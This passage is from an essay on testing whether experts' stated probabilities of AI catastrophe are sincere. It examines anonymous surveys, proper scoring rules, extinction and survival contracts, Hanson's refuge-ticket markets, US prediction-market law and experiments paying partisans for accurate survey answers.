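# Bets, markets and anonymous surveys as tests of sincere belief about AI risk

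## Stated and private estimates of AI risk

People who work on artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster, known as p(doom). Their public estimates cover nearly the whole range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist; around 20% from Elon Musk; and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gives no figure and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because people define "doom" loosely. It can mean *extinction* (all or nearly all humans die), *catastrophe* (a large but survivable loss of life, often 10% of humanity within five years), or humans losing control of society.

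The rest of the spread is harder to interpret. People who think AI catastrophe likely (*pessimists*) and people who think it very unlikely (*sceptics*) usually have a job, a cause or a reputation that one answer serves better than another. Their public estimates therefore reflect both belief and incentive, and listeners can't tell how much each contributes. A *posture* is an answer shaped by how its audience will take it rather than by what the speaker believes. Economists, psychologists and forecasters have several procedures for getting past posture, including anonymous surveys, payment for accuracy, bets and prediction markets. These are all forms of *elicitation*, which means drawing out a person's belief and recording it.

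The question of sincerity reached a very large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post for a communications gaffe or for fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Hubinger presumably wrote "earnestly" to head off the charge of marketing, but the word couldn't do that because a marketer would have used it too.

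### Incentives in both directions

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rejects several cynical explanations of why AI company staff talk about extinction. In these accounts, the staff might be trying to advertise how powerful their product is, draw attention away from nearer harms such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to trust a few large companies with AI and shut out everyone else.

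It is unclear whether talk of AI risk helps a company sell shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* (2026) described Hubinger's warning as a possible complication for the share sale. Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) called the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic later warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, where risk factors filled roughly 80 of 261 pages. The warning is weak evidence of belief either way, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

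Staff also face pressure to say less. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly to check how they would look. A former OpenAI researcher described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

Part of Alexander's case for sincerity is that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Another part is that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. This is good evidence that executives didn't invent the fear to sell shares, but much weaker evidence of what probability they assign to the danger. Someone who took it seriously in 2013 could hold almost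 any probability today, and one person's willingness to risk that much money to speak is little evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

Safety organisations have a reason to give high estimates, because their donors give money out of concern about the risk. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, the best-known of these donors, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. But such organisations also want officials to take them seriously, which is a reason to give lower estimates. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a dinner with an elected official at which Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official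 replied with a worry that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that the process could start in as little as three years.

Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, accuse many people in AI safety of not saying publicly that they think there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies unless AI progress stops. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, blames this silence on a preoccupation with respectability. Both writers campaign for blunter warnings, so it would help their case if many others privately agreed with them, and an anecdote about a dinner can't establish how many do.

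Academics have had their own reason to keep quiet. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off the field as "very fringe". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, prefaced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) by saying that voicing concern about the most severe risks "can be difficult". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private.

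*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on the prospect of a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the possibility at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. A scientist who shares Fermi's idea of caution can describe a 10% chance as "remote" without feeling dishonest.

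Sceptics have interests too. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander points out. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, said in a *New Yorker* profile of November 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Neither fact proves posture, and Alexander's test of timing helps LeCun as much as it helps Amodei: LeCun had already declined to join the early signatories of the 2023 statement, well before founding the company. (At the time LeCun led AI research at Meta, so the test doesn't clear him of every incentive.)

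### Posture, self-persuasion and selection

A set of public estimates can go wrong in three different ways. People can say things they don't believe, they can sincerely believe what it suits them to believe, or those who speak can be honest but unrepresentative of everyone who has a view.

Bengio's essay is a first-person account of sincere but convenient belief. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, read a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI, followed the arguments, and carried on "looking the other way". Bengio explains that taking the danger seriously meant questioning the value of one's own work. A perfectly anonymous questionnaire in 2020 would have correctly recorded that Bengio had little concern.

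Payment doesn't reliably remove this sort of error. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one game, offering either a $5 or a $50 gift certificate for a correct answer. Among fans whose favourite team was playing, 81.0% picked it when $5 was at stake and 75.7% when $50 was, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because a favourite team is sometimes the better team, they also compared these fans with neutral ones. The partisan fans were still biased towards their own team when $50 was at stake. The bias also persisted among the 313 participants who passed four checks that they believed their own predictions. Simmons and Massey concluded that a small share of the fans were probably just being loyal, but that most of the optimism was real.

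Preparing to argue for a position can also shift people's beliefs towards it within minutes. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitors at international debating tournaments, where organisers assign sides at random and allow fifteen minutes to prepare. Before anyone had spoken, debaters had already become more likely to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that their side would win in other rooms. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no detectable difference. These results don't justify assuming a proportionally larger effect in people whose job is to argue for or against AI risk for years, because the effect was about a fifth of the size found in laboratories, and experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted less.

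Fear also biases beliefs, usually toward comforting ones. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants, who were worse at recognising a pattern when it meant an electric shock or a loss of money. Paying for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the evidence clearer. The evidence on AI extinction is ambiguous and more thought may not clarify it, so there is little reason to expect payment to correct sincere errors about it.

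Selection can skew stated estimates of AI risk even if no individual's thinking is distorted. People who think the topic is silly mostly don't volunteer a p(doom). Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and the company now has more than 5,000 staff. Without a poll, readers can't assume that all of them share the view Hubinger attributes to "we". Surveyors can avoid this problem by choosing a population in advance and asking a broad sample of it, as AI Impacts, a research group, did with AI researchers. The median answer was at least 5% for extinction or something similar, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Anonymity may persuade a few more people to answer, but it can't correct a skewed selection of respondents.

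Anonymity and payment for accuracy therefore mainly discourage posturing. If someone's estimate stays the same under both, they probably believe it, but they may still be wrong for self-serving reasons.

### Hiding the name, rewarding accuracy, making error costly

If people adjust their stated estimates of AI risk to manage how others see them, their answers should change when a survey is anonymous. The direction should depend on whose opinion they were worried about. An academic afraid of looking alarmist should give a higher estimate, while an employee of a safety group who has been displaying commitment should give a lower one. In a survey of both groups, these shifts could cancel out and leave the average unchanged, so the comparison has to be made group by group. But a respondent who wants the published result to alarm or calm the public can shade an anonymous answer as easily as a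 signed one.

Rewarding accuracy gives respondents who answer out of loyalty a reason to say what they believe. A clean test of this is to randomly assign people to paid and unpaid versions of the same question. If unpaid answers are partly a show of loyalty, the estimates of pessimists and sceptics should be closer together in the paid version, and closer still as the payment grows. Direct payment fails for questions about extinction because, if it happened, nobody would be left to check the outcome or make the payment.

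Bets make people risk their own money on their estimates. Suppose a contract costs $10 and pays $100 if some event happens. Its *break-even probability*, at which a buyer expects neither to gain nor to lose, is 10%. Someone who really believes the probability is 20% expects to make $10 on each contract and should want to buy. Someone who believes it is 1% expects to make $9 by selling one. If people's public estimates are insincere, they will turn down bets that would be favorable according to those estimates. But people may also refuse because they dislike gambling, lack cash, or doubt that the other side will pay. And because betting is voluntary, those who do bet are likely to be unusually confident, which again creates a selection effect.

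### What an honest answer is worth

Some payment formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. For example, if an organiser pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever then happened, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects to earn most by reporting 0%. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting the probability they believe.

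The best-known example uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Let *q* be the forecaster's belief and *r* the report. The score the forecaster expects is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change the term *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The term (*r* − *q*)² is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. Suppose the forecaster starts with $100 and loses $100 times the Brier score.

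| Belief | Report | Expected cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | $2.25 |
| 10% | 1% | $0.81 |
| 5% | 1% | $0.16 |
| 1% | 0.01% | $0.01 |

The forecaster in the top row understates a belief fourfold and expects to lose (0.15)² of $100, or $2.25. In the bottom row, a hundredfold understatement costs about one cent. The loss under the Brier rule depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, and the difference between two small probabilities is always small. To make the hundredfold understatement cost even $10, the organiser would need a scale of about $100,000. Small payments therefore give forecasters little incentive to report small probabilities accurately, and sceptics differ from one another in this range. Even the $2.25 in the top row is a weak incentive compared with career concerns.

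Schwardmann and colleagues used a version of this formula that pays in lottery tickets, so that in theory honest reporting is the best strategy even for people who dislike financial risk. With their larger prize of €50, reporting 0.01% when you believe 1% would cost you half a cent.

A logarithmic rule, which penalises forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. At $100 per unit of natural logarithm, a forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.01% loses about $3.60 in expectation. One who believes 0.01% but reports 1% loses about 95 cents. The logarithmic rule therefore helps, but it discourages understating a risk more than overstating it.

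### The objection that the numbers are guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that putting probabilities on extinction by AI gives guesses undeserved authority. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only a few ways, and that none of them works here. Insurers estimate accident risk from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate the risk from large asteroids from data on small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, made a similar point to CNN, saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making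 a wild guess".

They argue that a good track record doesn't make the guess credible, for much the same reason that the one-cent penalty is so small. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. To be 95% sure that the honest forecaster would score better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score. A community of forecasters could therefore overstate rare dangers indefinitely without it showing in their scores.

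They also doubt that a forecaster has a single "true belief" that a scoring rule could elicit. A forecaster might give equal weight to three views of the risk, 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The best report under a proper scoring rule is the mean, about 3.4%, while the median is 0.1%. Both are honest summaries of the same state of mind, yet they differ by a factor of more than thirty.

As an argument about policy this is strong. Narayanan and Kapoor have no quarrel with forecasting AI risk as an academic activity; what they oppose is restricting people's freedom on the strength of the results. (They deliberately set aside the possibility that forecasters *under*state the risk, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A reader who doesn't share that view of the burden will find the argument less one-sided than they do.)

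But we can ask whether a belief is sincere without assuming that it is accurate. The football fans were sincere but wrong, and the experimenters could establish their sincerity without relying on their judgement of the game. Likewise, we can ask whether Hubinger really puts the chance of extinction above 10% even if 10% is a hopeless estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor need such answers to support their own claim that stating a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment to the cause. If they're right, we should expect safety researchers to give lower estimates when they answer anonymously.

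Vague beliefs limit what a comparison of stated and private estimates can show. Someone whose honest estimate ranges from 0.1% to 10% can tell a journalist 10% and an anonymous survey 1% without lying either time. A shift of that size in one person is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. The evidence is stronger if many people's estimates shift in the same direction whenever the audience changes.

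## Why a question about extinction cannot pay out

Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct. If the contract were on an election, a buyer who put the chance at 20% would pay up to 20 cents for it, ignoring interest. With extinction, the buyer also has to consider what the dollar would be worth when it was paid. Let *p* be the buyer's probability of extinction and *k* the value of a dollar in that outcome relative to a dollar now. The contract is then worth *p* × *k* to the buyer.

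If everyone dies in an afternoon, *k* is zero and the contract is worthless at any *p*. If people die more slowly and the exchange pays out while a few are still alive, *k* might be slightly above zero. If *k* is 0.01, a buyer who puts the risk at 20% will pay 0.2 × 0.01 dollars, or 0.2 cents. An observer can't infer the 20% from that bid, because a buyer with a *p* of 2% and a *k* of 0.1 would bid the same amount. So would someone who put the risk at 0.2% and hadn't considered what the money would buy. The observer could ask the buyer for *k*, but would then have to trust the answer, and the contract was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

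Sellers reveal even less about what they believe. A seller takes the buyer's money today and promises to pay a dollar if humanity goes extinct, when no court will enforce the promise. Even someone certain of extinction should therefore be glad to sell at any price above zero. A larger contract doesn't help, because a winning buyer would be dead and unable to spend the payout.

A buyer might hope to resell the contract at a profit when other people become more frightened, but every later buyer would also depend on reselling it, and the last would hold a contract that never pays. The price can rise for a while on the hope of further resale, as in a bubble, but it isn't tied to anyone's estimate of the risk.

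### Betting on survival instead

The natural fix is to reverse the contract so that it pays $1 if humans are still alive at the end of 2100. Winners could then spend their winnings, but they would have to wait 74 years. At a yearly return of 4%, a dollar at the end of 2100 is worth 1/1.04⁷⁴, or about 5.5 cents, today. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% would value the contract at 95% of that amount, compared with 80% for someone who puts the risk at 20%.

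| Yearly return the buyer wants | Value at 5% risk | Value at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.7 cents | 9.0 cents |
| 4% | 5.2 cents | 4.4 cents |
| 5% | 2.6 cents | 2.2 cents |

One of these two people thinks extinction is four times as likely as the other does, yet at a 4% discount rate their bids differ by less than a cent. Changing the discount rate by one percentage point changes the bids far more. A buyer who puts the risk at 5% and wants a 4.24% return will bid 4.4 cents, the same as a buyer who puts the risk at 20% and wants 4%, and few people know their own discount rate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

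Traders can't correct for discounting here in the usual way, which is to compare the contract to a safe bond that matures on the same date. If the bond costs 50 cents and a contract on an ordinary event costs 40, the implied probability of the event is roughly 80%. But a bond maturing in 2100, like the survival contract, pays only if somebody is alive to receive the money, so the two pay the same dollar in every outcome that anyone lives to see. A sceptic who could buy the bond for 5 cents would have no reason to pay 5.2 for the contract, and a pessimist would have no reason to sell the contract for 4.4. Even the small gap in the table would therefore disappear once people could trade both.

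Moving the deadline to 2030 would remove most of the discounting, but the contract would still in effect be a bond, and a pessimist who sold it would be borrowing money.

The survival contract also assumes that a dollar in 2100 will still buy roughly what people expect. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, an online essay about wagers on technologies with very good or very bad effects, notes that the payment currency may be missing or "altered beyond recognition". If AI makes everyone enormously rich, survivors could have little use for another dollar. A buyer might then bid low because they expect extinction or because they expect abundance.

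### Scoring rules that reach only survivors

Scoring rules fail for the same reason. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster with belief *q* who reports *r* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*². The first term is the penalty if extinction happens and the second is the penalty if it doesn't. An organiser can collect only the second. What the forecaster really expects to lose is therefore

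(1 − *q*)*r*²

which is smallest at *r* = 0 for every belief short of certainty. Suppose again that the forecaster starts with $100 and loses $100 times the score. Someone who believes 20% and says so expects to lose $3.20, someone who believes 5% and says so expects to lose 24 cents, and anyone who reports zero loses nothing. The rule charges people for honesty, and it charges pessimists most.

If money keeps some value *k* in the extinction outcome, the first term comes back with a weight of *k*. The best report is then

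*r* = *kq* / (1 − *q* + *kq*)

This holds for the logarithmic rule and every other proper scoring rule, because the forecaster multiplies the odds of extinction by *k* and then reports the resulting probability honestly. With *k* at 0.01, a forecaster who believes extinction is 20% likely should report 0.25%, one who believes 50% should report about 1%, and one who believes 90% should report about 8%. An organiser who knew *k* could undo the distortion, but *k*, like the belief, is known only to the forecaster.

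So an organiser who paid for accuracy on this question would do worse than one who paid nothing. Suppose researchers randomly assigned safety staff to paid and unpaid versions and found much lower estimates in the paid group. That would suggest the unpaid group had been exaggerating if the question were about football results, but on extinction we should expect the same gap from sincere pessimists who understood the payment formula.

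Only survivors can judge a forecast about extinction, so sceptics' forecasts look better whenever there is anyone to judge them. Survival to 2030 shouldn't count for much against a forecaster who said 20% by 2100, since that forecaster also thought it was the most likely outcome. But forecasters who care about their reputation in ten years' time have a reason to give a lower estimate than they believe.

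### Judges, partial disasters and the law

Those failures all come from the value of money. Other obstacles would remain even if a dollar kept its full value.

One problem is that somebody has to decide whether the event happened. An exchange could have a computer hold the stakes and pay out automatically, but the computer would need a reliable signal that nearly everyone had died, and nobody would be around to correct a false one.

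Extinction may also arrive in stages. If a plague left 50,000 people alive, a judge would have to decide whether "nearly all" humans had died, and the survivors would have more urgent needs than settling a bet. Money could also lose its value long before most people died. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that a large disruption can reduce productivity out of proportion to the initial damage, because it breaks up the coordination that modern economies depend on. A disaster that killed half of humanity might therefore leave *k* close to zero. One that killed a tenth might leave the banks open, and a winner who had lost a home might value a dollar more than before. A single loosely worded question would cover disasters that affect the value of money differently.

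American law creates a third obstacle. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives exchanges, can block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or crime if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Its 2011 rule, on its wording, banned all such contracts outright, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a replacement that allows case-by-case review, normally within 90 days. The new rule takes effect 60 days after publication. It is unlikely to help anyone who wants to trade on mass death, because the agency expects to find contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority" of cases, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day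 Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

The list doesn't mention extinction or AI. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the new rule covers a contract only if its settlement depends on an event within a listed activity. But under the CFTC's June proposal (2026), even a neutrally worded contract would involve war or assassination if either could trigger payment. The agency's example was a contract on whether the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro would be out of office by a certain date. Because an assassination could remove him, the contract would involve assassination unless its terms limited payment to causes such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

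On that reasoning, a plain contract on human extinction is a war contract, because a nuclear war could settle it. An exchange could exclude war, terrorism and crime and cover only deaths that an AI system caused without a human attacker. But then someone would have to establish the cause of the deaths. The June proposal also counted against a contract any payment conditions that the public could not verify.

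Representative Mike Levin and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the DEATH BETS Act in March 2026 to remove the agency's discretion. According to Levin's *Rep. Levin & Sen. Schiff Introduce New Bicameral Legislation* (2026), it would bar registered exchanges from listing any contract that mentions war, terrorism, assassination or the death of a particular person. In Schiff's (2026) announcement of the bill, Levin says that people had wagered more than half a billion dollars on the timing of US strikes on Iran. Evidently many people will bet on war when the winner can collect. Repealing all these rules would make an extinction contract legal but would not change its value, *p* × *k*.

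### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson proposed a way to raise *k* instead of working around it. If money loses its value as the end approaches, people could trade something that becomes more valuable. In the blog post *Refuge Markets*, Hanson suggested tickets to a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. It would house forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs. The doors would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. The organisers would auction tickets years ahead, and people could then trade them.

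The price of a refuge ticket rises with the risk of disaster, but it also rises for other reasons, such as people getting richer or interest rates falling. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposed pairing each refuge with a resort that offers the same plain living without the protection, such as a cheap hotel near an airport with the refuge dug underneath. The indicator of disaster is then the number of resort tickets that people will give for one refuge ticket. Hanson's example of a shelter costs $2 million and can keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

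For example, suppose a resort ticket for a certain date costs $1,000. Buyers think there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that seals the refuge on that date. They think a ticket would then have a 20% chance of saving their life, allowing for the risk that they arrive too late, and they would pay $1 million for their life. The protection is worth 0.001 × 0.2 × $1,000,000, or $200, so a refuge ticket costs $1,200 and the ratio is 1.2.

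Hanson gives the example of a conditional ticket that is valid only if the United States and Russia have just broken off diplomatic relations. Suppose traders put the chance of that at 5% and think a break would raise the chance of disaster to 1%. The conditional resort ticket costs 5% of $1,000, or $50. After a break the protection would be worth $2,000, so the conditional refuge ticket costs 5% of $3,000, or $150. The ratio of the refuge price to the resort price is now 3.

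The 5% cancels out of the ratio. The part of the ratio above 1, which is the value of the protection relative to the room, has gone from 0.2 to 2. An observer who knows neither the 20% nor the $1 million can still infer that traders think a break would make disaster ten times as likely, as long as those two numbers are the same with and without the break. The tickets are better for comparing risks than for measuring them, and Hanson mainly wanted comparisons, such as whether a geo-engineering programme would make disaster more or less likely.

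A reader of Hanson's first post objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets. In a later post, Hanson accepts that administrators might not honour tickets, but replies that this distorts traders' comparison of two policies only if the chance of it differs between them. That is a fair defence for geo-engineering but a weaker one for the diplomatic crisis, because confiscation is more likely if relations break off. To deal partly with holders who fail to arrive, Hanson suggests selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority. He leaves open how to correct for changes in the number of places available, and he concedes in the first post that someone would have to subsidise the scheme.

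Hanson thought that tickets to a real room would escape anti-gambling laws because they are contracts for a physical service. That seems plausible for an ordinary ticket, but one that becomes valid only after a diplomatic break looks more like a contract on an event.

The most serious limitation for AI, which *Bets on an Extreme Future* raises, is that ticket prices carry information only about futures in which a shelter helps. Many pessimists fear an AI system that could find and kill people in a shelter, or outlast their four years of food. If the 20% in the example is replaced with zero, the refuge ticket costs $1,000 whatever the chance of disaster. A pessimist who puts the chance of disaster at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% would then pay the same price, so the market would reflect fear of pandemics and nuclear war but not the disagreement about AI.

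### Who loses money by being wrong

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on catastrophic risks, grants in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that refuge tickets might solve the problem of collecting, because many disasters will leave survivors and others, such as a nuclear winter, will take time to kill everyone. (*Futarchy* is Hanson's scheme for letting betting markets guide policy, and *xrisks* are existential risks.) He objects that markets correct errors about such risks mostly in one direction. Traders who greatly overestimate the risk keep paying for protection they don't need and gradually lose their money. Traders who underestimate it lose nothing until a disaster happens, and even then they suffer only if the refuges honour their tickets and people outside fare worse.

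Suppose the true risk of disaster is 0.5% a year. One trader acts as if it were 5%, a second estimates it correctly, and a third thinks it is zero and sells protection to the other two. There is about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) that no disaster happens in 20 years, in which case the third trader ends up richest, even though the second was right about the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a community of forecasters could overstate rare dangers indefinitely without its scores showing it. Markets differ from scores because small overestimates carry a much larger penalty, though only if the person who makes them keeps buying. A trader who pays one cent for a $1 contract on a one-in-a-million event loses nearly the whole cent on average. At $1 per unit of score, the Brier penalty for the same mistake is a hundredth of a cent.

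Armstrong's objection is about accuracy, since a price set by complacent people can still reflect what they sincerely believe. The objection extends to sincerity when traders manage other people's money. A fund manager whose pay depends on yearly returns can sell protection against the risk, collect the income, and look shrewd for an entire career without believing that the risk is low.

Armstrong suggests a market in near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These events happen often enough, and leave enough people alive, that traders would lose money whether they overestimated or underestimated the odds.

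There are four ways around the payout problem. An organiser can replace extinction with a *proxy question*, whose answer bears on the long-run risk and arrives while people can still be paid. To stay closer to the original question, the organiser can ask about a smaller catastrophe that would leave most people alive and their banks operating. In *peer scoring*, the organiser keeps the question about extinction and rewards forecasters by comparing their answers with other people's. In a *prepaid bet*, the sceptic hands over the money at the start, so that the pessimist can spend it before any extinction happens.

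## Experiments on anonymity and payment in other fields

The effects of payment and anonymity are easier to judge on questions whose answers are known or will be known within months. Most of the controlled evidence on payment comes from American political surveys, where Democrats and Republicans disagree even about published statistics such as the unemployment rate. Each side's mistakes tend to favor its own party. Some of these people are misinformed, while others know the correct answer, or know that they don't know it, and still give the answer that favors their party.

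### Paying partisans for correct answers

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two experiments on nationally representative samples while George W. Bush was president, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each experiment had five questions about the economy, with a time limit to discourage looking up answers. A random subset of respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. An error counted as congenial if it favored the respondent's party, as when a Republican understated unemployment or a Democrat overstated it. Bias was the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones, so errors from ignorance should roughly cancel.

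Without payment, 39.6% of answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias by almost half, to 6.1 points, though the estimated reduction of 5.4 points is rough (standard error 2.6).

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found something similar in a 2008 national survey, where correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. In 2012 they ran a second experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid some people for answering "don't know" as well as for correct answers. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 25 cents, for example, someone whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right would earn more on average by choosing "don't know". People who were offered payment for "don't know" chose it nearly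 half the time.

The table shows the partisan gap in each experiment. For Prior and colleagues, the gap is the bias in percentage points. For Bullock and colleagues, it is the distance between the average Republican and Democratic answers as a percentage of the answer scale. The Bullock figures come from *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman's critical review of this research.

| Experiment | Unpaid | Paid for correct answers | Paid for "don't know" too |
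|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | 12.9 | 8.1 | not tested |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | 9.9 | 3.8 | not tested |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | 11.8 | 5.3 | not tested |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, one-question repeat | 36.6 | 23.4 | 14.4 |

The size of the payment may matter less than the reminder that comes with it. In 2008 Prior and colleagues gave a third group no money, only a message that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. Bias in that group was 3.4 points, about the same as in the paid group. Prior and colleagues suggest that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions until something prompts them not to. But Bullock and colleagues found that a similar appeal made no significant difference, so it would be risky to rely on one.

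Payment and appeals for accuracy reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics, who were also the most biased without this encouragement. Neither had an effect on people who knew little. This makes sense, because people can only hold back an awkward fact if they know it. If the same is true of AI risk, researchers should look for insincere claims among experts first, and a null result in a survey of the general public would be weak evidence about experts.

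### What payment might be doing instead

If the partisan gap shrinks when people are paid for correct answers, that doesn't prove they were lying before. Some may have given the first answer that suited their party, then thought harder once money was involved. Bullock and Lenz reviewed the field in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) and concluded that partisan gaps often don't come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is difficult to determine what does cause them.

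Payment also rewards agreement with the researcher's answer key, which isn't always the same as honesty. A voter who thinks the government fiddles the unemployment figures can still earn the money by giving the official figure. Malka and Adelman take this objection seriously, but Bullock and Lenz think it is unlikely to explain the results of surveys with equal numbers of questions favouring each party. The problem would be much bigger for AI risk, where there is no official figure and people paid for "accuracy" would have to work out what the organisers believed.

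The treatment of "don't know" is another weak point. In 2012 the unpaid group did not have this option. Another group was offered money for choosing it, and Bullock and colleagues placed each "don't know" at the middle of the scale. If all Republicans and Democrats give their own party's version, but half of each party is honestly guessing, the gap halves when the guessers take the money for "don't know", although nobody has lied. The fall from 5.8 to 2.8 is therefore better evidence that people were guessing than that they were insincere. A paid "don't know" would still be useful in surveys about AI risk. Hinton called such probabilities wild guesses, and the option would show how many other people privately feel the same about their own.

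Malka and Adelman's broadest complaint is that the early experiments used questions few people cared about. They point to later work by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar on bitterly disputed facts, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Without payment, the partisan gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment cut them by about a third. On questions about COVID-19, paying 25 cents or $1 per correct answer didn't narrow the gaps. On other disputed topics in the same survey, the gap averaged 32 points without payment and fell by 9 points with the 25-cent payment and 6 with the $1 payment.

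The experiments can't fully establish whether people sincerely believe their party's line on the questions that matter most to them or a dollar is too little to make them give it up. Prior and colleagues found weak evidence for the second explanation when they added President Bush's name to the questions for half of the 2008 sample. The effect of payment and appeals dropped by about half, although that drop could be due to chance. The name gave nobody new information about the economy, so if the drop is real, it came from a stronger pull towards the party line.

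An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews, which Malka and Adelman also describe, shows how easily payment can become less effective. All participants could earn money for correct answers, some for their own answer and others only if a majority of their group voted for the correct one. The partisan gap was about 5 points when people were paid for their own answers and 13 when payment depended on the group's vote, presumably because a single vote rarely decides the result, so voting out of party loyalty rarely reduces a person's earnings. A forecasting project that pays a team for its joint estimate of AI risk would weaken its incentive in the same way.

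### Bets on events still to come

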